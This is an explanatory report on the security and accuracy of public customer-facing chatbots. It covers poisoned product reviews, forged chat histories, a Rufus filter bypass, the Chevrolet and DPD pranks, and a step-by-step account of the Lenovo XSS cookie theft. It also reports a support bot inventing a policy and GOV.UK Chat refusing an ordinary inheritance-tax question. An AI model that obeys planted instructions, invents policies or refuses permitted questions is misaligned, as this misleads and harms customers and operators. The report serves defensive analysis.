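Fifteen of the plugins can automatically copy a website's pages into the chatbot's knowledge base. They copy all the visible text, including anything customers have written. Many repeat the copying at intervals, so a new review can enter the knowledge base without anyone approving it for that purpose.

Kaya and colleagues randomly chose 100 online shops whose working chatbots used the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of them, and 36 of those shops displayed them on product pages. The team asked each of the 36 chatbots up to five questions, such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen gave details from the reviews.

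With a sample of 100, the true share of exposed shops could be from about 7% to 21%. The count is probably low because some chatbots that declined to discuss individual customers may still have had access to the reviews. Text from outsiders can also enter through guest posts, social media feeds and support threads, which the test didn't cover.

This route lets an attacker harm other customers, rather than only get a false answer themselves, because an instruction planted in a review stays in the chatbot's knowledge base. A guardrail that checks only visitors' questions would miss the attack, since the affected customers ask ordinary questions. One review can affect everyone who asks about the product until someone deletes it and updates the chatbot's copy.

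Many of the plugins make such an instruction more likely to work. Seven insert retrieved text under the system role, and only one uses the tool role, which was the safest in the simulation. An attacker may not need an instruction. If they post a fake review saying that a bottle leaks, the chatbot could repeat the claim in an answer that appears to come from the shop.

For ethical reasons, the researchers planted nothing on real websites. The 13% is therefore the share of shops where the route was open. It doesn't measure how many attackers had used the route or how often they would succeed. Landerer and colleagues examined 28 sites and reported one example of poisoned content and two more sites at risk, but their poster doesn't describe what the poisoned content did.

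The admissions assistant isn't exposed in this way as long as it searches only a handbook that staff edit. It would be exposed if someone set the plugin to copy the department's whole website and the site included a student forum or comments under news posts.

### Missing logs and partial fixes

A site owner would have had trouble noticing either attack. None of the eight plugins showed any sign of forged messages in the owner's dashboard. The dashboards listed the chatbot's original greeting even if the attacker had replaced it, and they left out system messages. Owners using some WordPress plugins could find the messages actually sent in OpenAI's records, if they knew to look there. All but two of the plugins that fetch website content hid the retrieved text, so an owner who saw a strange answer couldn't trace it to the planted review that caused it.

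These gaps also limit what anyone can learn about real attacks. If 8,000 owners reported no forged conversations, their reports would be almost no evidence of how many occurred, because their dashboards would look the same whether or not there were any.

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues told the developers of all eight plugins about the forged-history flaw, and four replied within three days. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation history to its own servers and added stricter prompt templates that forbid coding. The researchers think the coding ban was probably a response to abuse that users had reported, which would be indirect evidence that people were already using these chatbots for free coding.

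Another developer said some customers' workflows depend on being able to modify messages. Its plugin remained vulnerable but now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six developers had not fixed the flaw when the study came out. By the April 2025 counts, the one complete fix covered about 7,600 sites, while about 5,700 sites used plugins that were still vulnerable. The team also warned the developers of the two most popular plugins about customer reviews, and neither acted.

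Attackers can target the dashboard itself. In *Taking over AI chatbots*, Robinson describes a flaw that his security firm found in SmartSearch WP, a WordPress chatbot plugin with just over 30 active installations. A visitor who wasn't signed in could send the chatbot a message containing code, which the plugin stored in the chat log. When an administrator opened the log, the code ran in the administrator's browser, and the testers used it to send the site's API key to a server they controlled. This is the transcript-viewer attack that the admissions department rated unlikely. The developer has since fixed the flaw, and Robinson doesn't report that any criminal used it.

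### Scanning for open model servers

Researchers observe attackers directly by setting up honeypots, fake systems with no legitimate users, and recording who contacts them. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) used a honeypot that imitated Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer that requires no password by default. The honeypot returned plausible prepared answers instead of running a model. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* describes a honeypot run by the security company GreyNoise. Two other companies have published their own results, Pillar Security in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) and Zenity Labs in *Scanning for AI*.

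| Honeypots | Period | Traffic recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,000 sessions |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions |
| Zenity Labs | February to June 2026 | Tens of thousands of requests |
| Elzer and colleagues | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 interactions |

These totals are much larger than the number of attackers. According to *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, two internet addresses produced 80,469 of GreyNoise's sessions, nearly nine-tenths of the total, in eleven days. Elzer and colleagues recorded 2,793 addresses. The typical address sent two or three requests, but one sent 63,690, more than a fifth of all the traffic.

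Most of the traffic was also reconnaissance, meant to find out whether a server was running and which models it offered. According to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026), one of the most common test questions in the GreyNoise data asked how many states the United States has, what the date was and which model was answering. GreyNoise's researcher concluded that a professional group was compiling a list of targets. That is a reasonable reading of such a systematic search, but it doesn't establish what the group did next. Zenity Labs states that the requests it describes contained no exploit.

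Elzer and colleagues recorded some attempts to do damage, including attempts to install cryptocurrency-mining software, exhaust the server's resources and inject prompts. These were real attacks by strangers, but the target was a decoy, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

These figures cannot be used as $N$, the number of attempts that the admissions assistant should expect. The honeypots imitated model servers that anyone could reach directly, whereas visitors to a website chatbot normally reach the model through the operator's own server. The figures would apply if the department ran its own model server and left it open to the internet. A university address would offer no protection, because Elzer and colleagues placed half their honeypots on a university network and saw very similar behaviour there and in a commercial data centre.

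### Resold access and free coding

Cohen and Fogel go beyond the scanning studies by tracing how criminals profit from the open AI services they find. Automated programs search for these services, and a second set of machines tests the promising ones, typically two to eight hours after the scan. A marketplace called silver.inc then sells access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, without the providers' permission. The owner of the hijacked account pays for the use. The number of victims and the amount stolen are unknown.

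Cohen and Fogel list customer support and sales chatbots without authentication or rate limits among the targets, but give no count. Pillar Security sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making the list long. A reseller would probably prefer an open model server, since its buyers would get the model without a shop's system prompt or a limit on reply length.

People do try to get free computing from public chatbots, but it is hard to say how often. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* examined viral posts from spring 2026 claiming that McDonald's support chatbot would debug code. A source familiar with McDonald's internal investigation said that the company had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were believed to be fakes. A Chipotle spokesperson called a viral post about the company's chatbot, Pepper, "Photoshopped", and said that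 Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't code.

That denial conflicts with Gizmodo's later account, in which developers connected Pepper to a coding program and Chipotle then changed its software to stop them. Published code that other people could try is better evidence than a screenshot, so the later account seems more likely to be right about what Pepper could do. But it doesn't show how much anyone used the project. Its 824 stars on GitHub measure interest, not the number of requests Chipotle paid for.

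Fast Company reports that in late 2025 Reddit users worked out that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, ran on Anthropic's Claude behind a simple keyword filter. They bypassed the filter and used the model, which normally costs money, for free. Lasso Security, which studied the bypass, described the processing costs as significant, but the article gives no amount.

### Hidden instructions on the open web

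*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions planted on ordinary websites and confirmed about 15,300 instances, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. A small set of templates accounted for 95% of the instances.

The researchers interpret these instructions as part of a change in how websites respond to visiting AI agents. They cite earlier reports of sites whose owners apparently wanted to confuse, redirect or detect such agents. Many of the 15,300 instances may therefore be defensive and are not necessarily malicious. They still show that outsiders already write text for models to read, and that a chatbot that searches the open web will occasionally retrieve some of it. The average of one in 78,000 is also a poor guide to the risk for any particular chatbot, because someone who wants to mislead its users will plant text on the pages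 it is most likely to fetch.

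## GOV.UK Chat: evidence from a government service tested in public

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) recorded 508 jailbreak attempts during two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the guidance on the government's website. GDS reported that its safeguards stopped all of them. Outsiders can measure how many chatbots have a weakness, but usually only the operator can count attempts to exploit one. GDS has also published an accuracy score and much of the chatbot's documentation, so readers can compare attacks with ordinary mistakes in the same service.

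### From red teaming to a phone app

GDS built the first prototype in July 2023. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) describes five phases of testing. Three were internal and included red teaming, in which colleagues from across government tried to make the chatbot misbehave. A dozen users then tried it, and GDS invited 1,000 more to a private pilot. The answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK, and some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

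In November 2024, GDS put links to the chatbot on selected business pages and admitted people from a waiting list, as it explained in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). GDS ran the next pilot inside the GOV.UK app, for iPhone users only. It opened the chatbot to all app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May.

| Stage | Model | Users | Questions |
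|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 invited | Unpublished |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, four weeks in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 641 | 2,670 |
| First weeks in the app, from 26 March 2026 | Claude, version unpublished | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 |

The pilot figures come from GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and the figures for the first weeks in the app come from GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

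In March 2026, GDS planned to start testing the chatbot across the website later that year. After the May launch, it said only that it would explore the web "in the future". *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), which GDS published in August, still calls the chatbot experimental and announces no website release. A web version exists, but *Support GOV.UK Chat*, a page for government developers, describes it as a place for departments to test the chatbot.

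The government has since moved GDS from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the department responsible for culture and media, according to CNews' *Британскую госслужбу цифровых услуг отфутболивают в третье по счету ведомство* (2026), which relays a report by The Register. The chatbot's October 2025 privacy notice names DSIT as the data controller, the body legally responsible for users' data, so the notice may need updating.

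### What limits the damage

The chatbot is semi-public. Users must sign in with GOV.UK One Login, the government's account system, but they need only an email address and a password and don't have to prove their identity, according to *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns on tax for people who can't afford advisers, published that guide.

The most detailed account of the design is the transparency record DSIT published in October 2025 for the app pilot. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, many of which aren't guidance. GDS uses metadata to exclude from the search index whole documents that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot. This left about 100,000 pages at the time of the record, and GDS gave a figure of 80,000 at the launch. The filter could miss a name on a page whose metadata looks harmless,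 but that page is already public.

Outsiders can't add anything directly to the index, because GOV.UK's own publishing system sends it each new or changed page (*Message Queue consumption*). At some of the shops that Kaya and colleagues examined, an attacker could plant an instruction in a product review. To do the same here, an attacker would have to publish on GOV.UK or get text into something a department publishes. Many departments publish there, so this protection depends on the security of a large number of editors' accounts.

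The chatbot also has no access to anyone's case. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice, it cannot access other departments' services, such as Universal Credit, or anything a person submitted when applying for a passport. The chatbot makes no decisions and takes no actions. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that it uses tool calling only to choose a type of reply, such as a greeting, an answer from guidance or a response to a request for advice. An attacker who hijacked that choice would get the wrong type of reply.

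An attacker who fully controlled the model's output would get only the prompts, extracts from public pages, any text they wanted on their own screen, and some computing power. These limits come from what GDS connected to the model, so they hold even if every guardrail fails.

### The checks around each question

The server first searches the question for text that looks like a phone number, email address or payment card number. If it finds any, it rejects the question and tells the user. The search misses private facts in other forms. *Government launches AI chatbot*, a review by the consumer organisation Which?, notes that users can include their salary.

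A language model then checks whether the question is a jailbreak attempt and returns a pass or a fail. After the chatbot has written an answer, another model call compares it with a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any rules the answer breaks. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* documents both checks and gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the second check looks for. If the pattern search misses personal data, the second check may still keep it out of the answer, but the model will already have processed it.

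The answer check has to run on the whole answer before the user sees any of it, which contributes to the wait, which averaged 10.7 seconds. GDS would like to show the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest, and users liked this in tests, but GDS would have to redesign some of the guardrails first.

GDS decided to publish the code for GOV.UK Chat but keeps the wording of its prompts and rules secret. According to *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), which records that decision, jailbreak testing showed that seeing the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. The prompts also contain inflammatory examples of what the chatbot must not write, which could embarrass GDS if quoted out of context.

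Limits on use are less clear. The *GOV.UK Chat* terms (2025) set no maximum number of questions. GDS's August 2026 post mentions a character limit on each question without giving the number. GDS may well limit how fast one account can send questions, but if it doesn't, a script could keep trying variations of an attack until one works.

### A year of questions in the log

The chatbot's own records are the most sensitive data it holds. GDS keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months. A code from each user's One Login account links their questions into a conversation history. Users can clear this history from their phone, but the server keeps its copy for the full 12 months. Which? reports that the government stores this data separately from One Login identities.

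Authorised members of the GDS team can read the records through an administration system that logs their access, and they also analyse the data in Google's BigQuery. The Anthropic model runs on Amazon's servers in accounts that GDS controls, and Anthropic can't see the questions.

The terms and a warning in the app both tell users not to enter personal data. Comments on GDS's own blog suggest that some users will enter it anyway. Readers mistook the comments section under GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) for a helpdesk, and staff had to remove personal details from at least five comments. Under the launch post, someone tried to give a passport number and a visa application number. DSIT lists neither format for the chatbot's filter, though the list may be incomplete.

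Users asked GOV.UK Chat about 300 questions a day in its first weeks in the app. At that rate, the log would hold around 110,000 questions after a year, many about benefits, tax and visas. A thief who linked one person's questions could learn about a pregnancy, a debt or an immigration problem.

### What 508 blocked attempts can show

The two pilots received 26,508 questions, of which about 1.9% were jailbreak attempts, assuming each attempt was a single question. At most 4.7% of users tried one, a figure that assumes every attempt came from a different person.

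GDS reported no successes, but this doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no successes in 508 attempts is $(1-p)^{508}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/508} \approx 0.59\%.$$

Any success rate above 0.5% would have given a more than 95% chance of at least one success in the pilots, so a rate of 0.5% is still compatible with their results. At that rate, someone who made 500 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

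The bound assumes that the attempts were independent, and they probably weren't. After a failed attempt, people often try the same idea again in slightly different words. If 50 people had each tried one idea about ten times, the pilots would have tested only 50 ideas, and the upper bound would be 5.8%.

It also assumes that the attempts were typical of those the chatbot will face. The 508 attempts were spread over two versions with different models, and GDS hasn't published how many each received. If each version's share of the attempts matched its share of the questions, only about 51 were against the app version, which is closer to the one in use now. Those 51 attempts alone would give an upper bound of 5.7%.

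Pilot users were also mostly people with a question about government, and they were offered no prize for breaking the chatbot. In the first Gray Swan competition, 3.4% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, 508 attempts would have produced about 17 successes. The difference could mean that GDS's defences are better than those in the competition, or that the pilot users were less skilled and less persistent.

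GDS hasn't explained how it identified the attempts, which matters even more. If the count came from the jailbreak check, "all blocked" is close to true by definition, because the check stops the questions it flags. An attack it missed would be counted as an ordinary question. Some of the 508 may also have been honest questions. Shire and Kim's best detector wrongly flagged 1.24% of ordinary inputs, and at that rate 26,000 harmless questions would produce about 320 false alarms. If only half of the 508 were real attacks, the upper bound would double to 1.2%.

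GDS could also have found successful attacks by reading transcripts. In the web pilot, staff reviewed 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, or about 4.5% of the total. Suppose that ten successful attacks had gone unnoticed in that pilot. If the sample was random, the chance that it contained none of them is

$$(1 - 0.045)^{10} \approx 63\%.$$

GDS counted its own successes and failures and cited the result as a reason for wider release, but it has been frank about the limits of its defences. Before the web pilot, it disclosed in a post on jailbreaking, *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), that internal testers had jailbroken the chatbot and that others still might. According to DSIT's record, later tests by the UK AI Security Institute and a separate IT security assessment found the chatbot resilient overall, but the testers warned that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail.

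The count is more useful as an estimate of how often people attack. At a rate of about 2% of questions, the admissions assistant might receive around 115 jailbreak attempts among its 6,000 questions a month. That is only a rough guide, since GDS's definition of jailbreaking may differ from the department's. In DSIT's record, the word covers any output outside the chatbot's intended use, which would include a history essay.

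### How GDS judged accuracy

GDS's latest accuracy score for GOV.UK Chat was 90% across all topics, up from 76% in its earliest benchmark. Subject experts assessed some answers, and automated tools, including language models, assessed others. The automated measures included whether the facts in an answer were right, whether it left any out, and whether it kept to the retrieved guidance.

An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says that "inaccurate" answers often addressed only part of a question. The chatbot is also designed to give partial answers when the guidance doesn't cover the whole question. The remaining 10% therefore includes incomplete answers, and GDS hasn't published how many were false. AI Answers in Canada scored 96.7%, but its reviewers may have used a different standard, so the two scores don't show which chatbot is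 better.

The 90% accuracy score also leaves out questions that got no answer. The chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the score applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions would get an accurate answer, nine would get an inaccurate one and 12 would get no answer.

An incomplete answer can do as much harm as a false one if it omits an exception that applies to the user. Many tax rules have exceptions, and tax was among the topics users asked about most.

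### Criticism of the tax answers

Tax specialists and journalists tested the chatbot soon after its launch. Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, sent it questions that The Times published. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* includes some of them. LITRG and Which? ran their own tests.

| Tester | Question | Chatbot's response | Assessment |
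|---|---|---|---|
| LITRG | Does £5,000 of bank interest require a tax return? | It is below the £10,000 threshold, but other factors may matter | Comprehensive and useful |
| LITRG | Is capital gains tax due on a house given to a sister? | No | Wrong, because the tax generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value |
| LITRG | Must someone with a £33,000 pension repay a winter fuel payment? | No, followed by advice to check the income threshold | Misleading, because other income could take the person over £35,000 |
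| Neidle, reported by LBC | Does a £1,000 rise from £99,000 affect tax-free childcare? | No, because the scheme has no upper income limit | Wrong about the limit, which is £100,000 |
| Neidle, reported by LBC | Is tax due on two MacBooks sold for £1,300? | It depends on whether capital gains tax applies to the profit | Capital gains tax doesn't apply to a MacBook |
| Which? | How can I reduce inheritance tax on my estate? | Refused, even after rewording | No help with a common question |

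LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. The published answers are also only a selection, in which striking failures may be overrepresented. These examples therefore can't establish an error rate, but they show that some failures are confident false statements about money, and that a reader who stops after the first sentence can miss an important condition.

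The inheritance tax refusal is a different kind of failure. The Which? writer received messages including one that the answer had not met the chatbot's content guidelines, so the output check probably blocked it for resembling advice. GDS designed the chatbot to avoid giving advice, but GOV.UK guidance contains general rules on inheritance tax that a reader could reasonably want explained.

Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, defended the chatbot to The Times. LBC quotes him as saying that it had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was "much more accurate than the human context". LBC's report includes no figures for human advisers and no response from him on the individual answers. The government also argued that the chatbot provides information and doesn't advise. Neidle replied that it gives the impression of advising, which is plausible because it answered "No" to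 a question about someone's own pension.

GDS has known since 2023 that the GOV.UK name made some people trust the chatbot too much. Even so, the government's launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promises "clear, reliable answers instantly", while the terms make users responsible for checking each answer.

Users bear most of the cost of a mistake. Which? says that someone who follows a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. Incorrect advice can bind HMRC, the tax authority, only if it was reasonable to rely on it and if enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. The chatbot's repeated warnings make a claim on these grounds unlikely to succeed. LITRG advises people to screenshot the answers they receive.

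### Whether errors mislead more people than attacks

The 15,000 questions from the first weeks in the app allow a rough comparison of inaccurate answers with successful jailbreaks. GDS reported the same level of performance as in the app pilot. If all the questions were within the chatbot's scope, it would have answered 13,200 of them, about 1,320 inaccurately. If 1.9% of the questions were jailbreak attempts, that would be about 290, and fewer than two would have succeeded at the 0.59% upper bound on the success rate.

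Both numbers are uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the success rate. Even if all 290 attempts had succeeded, each would have shown unwanted text to a person who had asked for it. GDS made this argument in 2024, writing that ordinary users were highly unlikely to see the results of jailbreaking. By contrast, the people who received the 1,320 inaccurate answers had asked honest questions and had reason to believe them.

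Far fewer than 1,320 people were misled, since many of the answers were only incomplete and some readers followed the links. If one inaccurate answer in five contained a serious error or omission, and one reader in ten acted on it without checking, about 26 people would still have been misled in seven weeks, some of whom could lose childcare support or face an unexpected tax bill. Ordinary errors therefore almost certainly mislead more people here than jailbreaking does. New York City's MyCity chatbot also became known mainly for its wrong answers to honest questions.

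An attack that altered the guidance could reverse the comparison. But as with the admissions handbook, anyone able to plant a false threshold in the guidance could mislead the page's readers without the chatbot.

GDS's plans could also change the balance. In December 2025, it was exploring simple transactions through the chatbot and handing users over to departments' support staff or AI agents. An agent that can submit forms could make a false declaration in the user's name because of an injected instruction or an ordinary misunderstanding. Handing over a conversation would pass text written by a stranger to an official or another model with access to case files that the present chatbot can't open.

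## Incidents in which the damage stayed small, and in which it did not

Journalists, security researchers and one tribunal have traced several public chatbot failures closely enough to show who caused them, what the system could access and who bore the losses. In some cases, people deliberately manipulated the model. In others, the chatbot misled customers without any attacker involved, or a flaw in the surrounding software exposed accounts and records. How foolish a chatbot looked did not reliably indicate how much harm it could do.

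### Pranks on a car dealer and a parcel company

In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealer in California. He saw that ChatGPT powered the chat window and, to find out how general the chatbot was, asked it for a Python program. It wrote one, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), and White's screenshots soon spread across social media. White used no attack technique, because nothing stopped the model from answering his off-topic request.

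Other people then tried to get better deals from the chatbot. Chris Bakke got it to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Colin Fraser pretended to be a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The Decoder reports that this reduced the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added a luxury weekend at a resort.

Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, quickly shut it down on that dealer's site. The dealer lost a sales tool and suffered some ridicule, but there is no report that anyone got a car. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that the chatbot never disclosed confidential dealership data and that visitors had spent hours on attempts that mostly failed. He had an interest in saying so, but the reporter reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused.

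Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers used Fullpath's chatbots, so the weakness probably wasn't limited to Watsonville. The fix also reached other dealers. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* describes tests on their sites about a day after the first reports, in which the chatbots refused questions unrelated to cars.

Fraser's discount could have cost the dealer more than Bakke's $1 price, which no salesperson would honour. Fraser's $1,333 off a used car was about 7%, which looks like an ordinary deal, so an employee who found it in a transcript might have honoured it without asking who had proposed it.

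In January 2024, a customer named Ashley Beauchamp embarrassed the parcel company DPD while looking for a missing parcel. Boyle (2024) reports in *DPD customer service chatbot swears and says company is ‘worst delivery firm’* that the chatbot couldn't give him any information about the parcel or pass him on to a human. He then got the chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. When TechInformed covered the incident, he still hadn't found the parcel, and his post had over 25,000 likes.

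According to Fortune (2024), DPD said an error had occurred after a system update and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. DPD also said it had used an AI element successfully for several years, according to IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*. If DPD's explanation is right, an update removed a safeguard that had worked until then, which is a reason to repeat tests after every change.

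Beauchamp's manipulation did little harm because the chatbot apparently had no access to parcels, so it couldn't have redirected one even if it had followed every instruction. The same limit made it useless to him as a real customer, before he began the prank. Neither DPD nor the car dealer published what its incident cost. Both chatbots ran on models that are now old, so the cases are better evidence of what follows from a successful prank than of how easily one would succeed today.

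### The airline that had to honour a wrong answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website. In reply to a question, the website's chatbot wrote that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for a partial refund on 17 November and spent months corresponding with the airline. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but Air Canada didn't pay the refund.

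Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to prove five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
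5. This reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, as its customer, a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and that it had not taken that care with the chatbot. The airline objected that Moffatt could have read the correct rule on another page of the site. Rivers found his reliance on the chatbot reasonable because the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the website against another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if he had had to pay the full fare.

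Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the company's website, and the company responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

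Having the correct page one click away did not help the airline, which matters for operators who put a link under every answer. The ruling doesn't depend on how the chatbot produced its text. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the technology, so the chatbot may not have been an LLM.

### Whether the ruling covers a tricked chatbot

Other tribunals and courts don't have to follow this decision, so it is more useful as an example of how an adjudicator might reason than as a rule. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it to fellow lawyers as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls it an incremental development because earlier law had already dealt with liability for pre-programmed automated tools.

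That reasoning is little help to someone who extracts an answer on purpose. If Bakke had sued for the Tahoe, claiming negligent misrepresentation, he might have shown that the dealer owed him a duty of care and had been careless about what its chatbot could say. But he could hardly have shown that he reasonably relied on its answer, because he had worked to get the chatbot to name an absurd price.

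Bakke would also have had no loss. Rivers explains that damages should put claimants where they would have been if nobody had made the false statement. Without the chatbot's reply, he would still have had his dollar and no Tahoe.

A buyer could instead claim that the chat had created a contract. One reader commenting on The Autopian's report argued that the dealer had apparently authorised the chatbot to make deals. Another argued that a contract fails when one side knows the other never intended its terms. Rivers did not have to decide whether a chat can create a contract, because Moffatt's case rested on wrong information about a refund.

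The difficult cases fall between Moffatt and Bakke. For example, an applicant might ask the admissions assistant, "I can still get the fee waived after I enrol, can't I?" and the model might agree. Her wording led the model towards that answer, but she was not trying to trick it and may believe what it says. An applicant who has read the correct rule and keeps rephrasing the question until the model contradicts that rule is closer to Bakke.

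The decision also does not settle how much a disclaimer would protect a company. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal the relevant text, so Rivers rejected that defence for lack of evidence. A clear warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would weaken one of his premises, that Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the website was accurate, but this might not be enough to protect a company that invites people to use the chatbot for this kind of information.

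The department's position is uncertain for other reasons. Rivers based the duty of care on a commercial relationship, and a free public service may not have one with its users. A university that charges tuition fees is probably closer to the airline. Its applicants would find it harder to put a price on their loss, because a missed year can't be calculated as the difference between two fares.

### MyCity's advice and Cursor's invented policy

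New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check city rules. When journalists tested it in 2024, its answers suggested that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. It also told businesses that they could refuse cash, which city law had forbidden since 2020, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. No attacker was involved, and the journalists asked questions that a business owner might well ask.

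These answers were most likely to harm people other than the chatbot's users. A restaurant owner who followed the advice on tips would have gained money at first, and the waiters would have lost it without seeing the chat. The published accounts don't identify anyone who acted on the advice, so nobody knows how many workers or tenants it harmed, if any.

The city kept the chatbot online. In April 2024, The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reported that Mayor Eric Adams had acknowledged problems but said the chatbot needed real-world use to improve. The city added a notice telling visitors not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, improved some answers, and seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would accept.

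His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) cites a reported cost of nearly $600,000 for building the chatbot's foundations, but could not establish what it cost to run. The $100 million figure in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* is for the whole MyCity portal. By 4 February 2026, the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a message saying the beta test had ended.

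The MyCity chatbot stayed online for about 22 months after the April 2024 report. DPD and the car dealer switched theirs off within about two days, although the swearing and the fake car sale had misled nobody. Both companies faced viral ridicule, while people who could have been harmed by MyCity's answers had no easy way to notice the errors. An operator that reacts only to embarrassment will be slowest to respond to the errors that matter most to other people.

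Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, had a similar problem in April 2025, when its AI support bot invented a policy in an email to a customer. The software was logging customers out when they switched devices, and one of them wrote to support. The bot, named "Sam", replied that Cursor was designed to work with one device per subscription, according to eWeek. The company later said the logouts might be a bug.

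Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, but does not say how many. Co-founder Michael Truell corrected the answer on Reddit and apologised. The bot did this damage by describing a fault as a deliberate policy, which required no access to accounts. Customers then had reason to leave rather than report the fault. The bot's human name made things worse, because readers had no cue to doubt the reply.

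### How text from Lenovo's chatbot could take over a staff account

Lenovo's website had a chatbot called Lena that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer customers' questions. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how a single message of about 400 characters could expose a support agent's session cookie, the data a browser sends to show that its user has already signed in. Someone who steals this cookie can often use the account without the password.

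The attack worked because several parts of the system trusted text that they should have treated as suspect:

1. The visitor asked an ordinary product question and told the chatbot to format its answer as HTML, the language of web pages. The requested format included an instruction for the browser that would read it.
2. The model complied, and Lenovo's server saved the reply in the conversation history without making it harmless.
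3. The visitor asked for a human. A support agent opened the conversation, and the agent's browser ran the instruction instead of displaying it as text.
4. The instruction sent the agent's session cookie to a server that the researchers controlled.

These steps required the model only to write text, not to call a tool or read a private record. An account takeover can therefore start from a text-only chatbot if someone with more access later opens its output in a browser that treats it as code. Answering the third question in the full-obedience test, about where the output goes and how programs display it, would have revealed the danger without any jailbreak attempts.

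In the WordPress plugin flaw that Robinson found, the visitor wrote the code, while at Lenovo the model wrote it at the visitor's request. A server that checks only visitors' messages could miss code written by the model, because the harmful version first appears in the reply. Encoding the output before display would stop both attacks.

Cybernews warned that an attacker signed in as an agent could read other customers' chats. It also suggested that the flaw might let an attacker run commands on Lenovo's systems, but the researchers didn't try this. Code running in a browser normally can't control the computer it runs on, so this claim needs more evidence than the claim of cookie theft. Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and said it had fixed it without putting customers at risk. CPO Magazine said it was unclear whether anyone had exploited the flaw before then.

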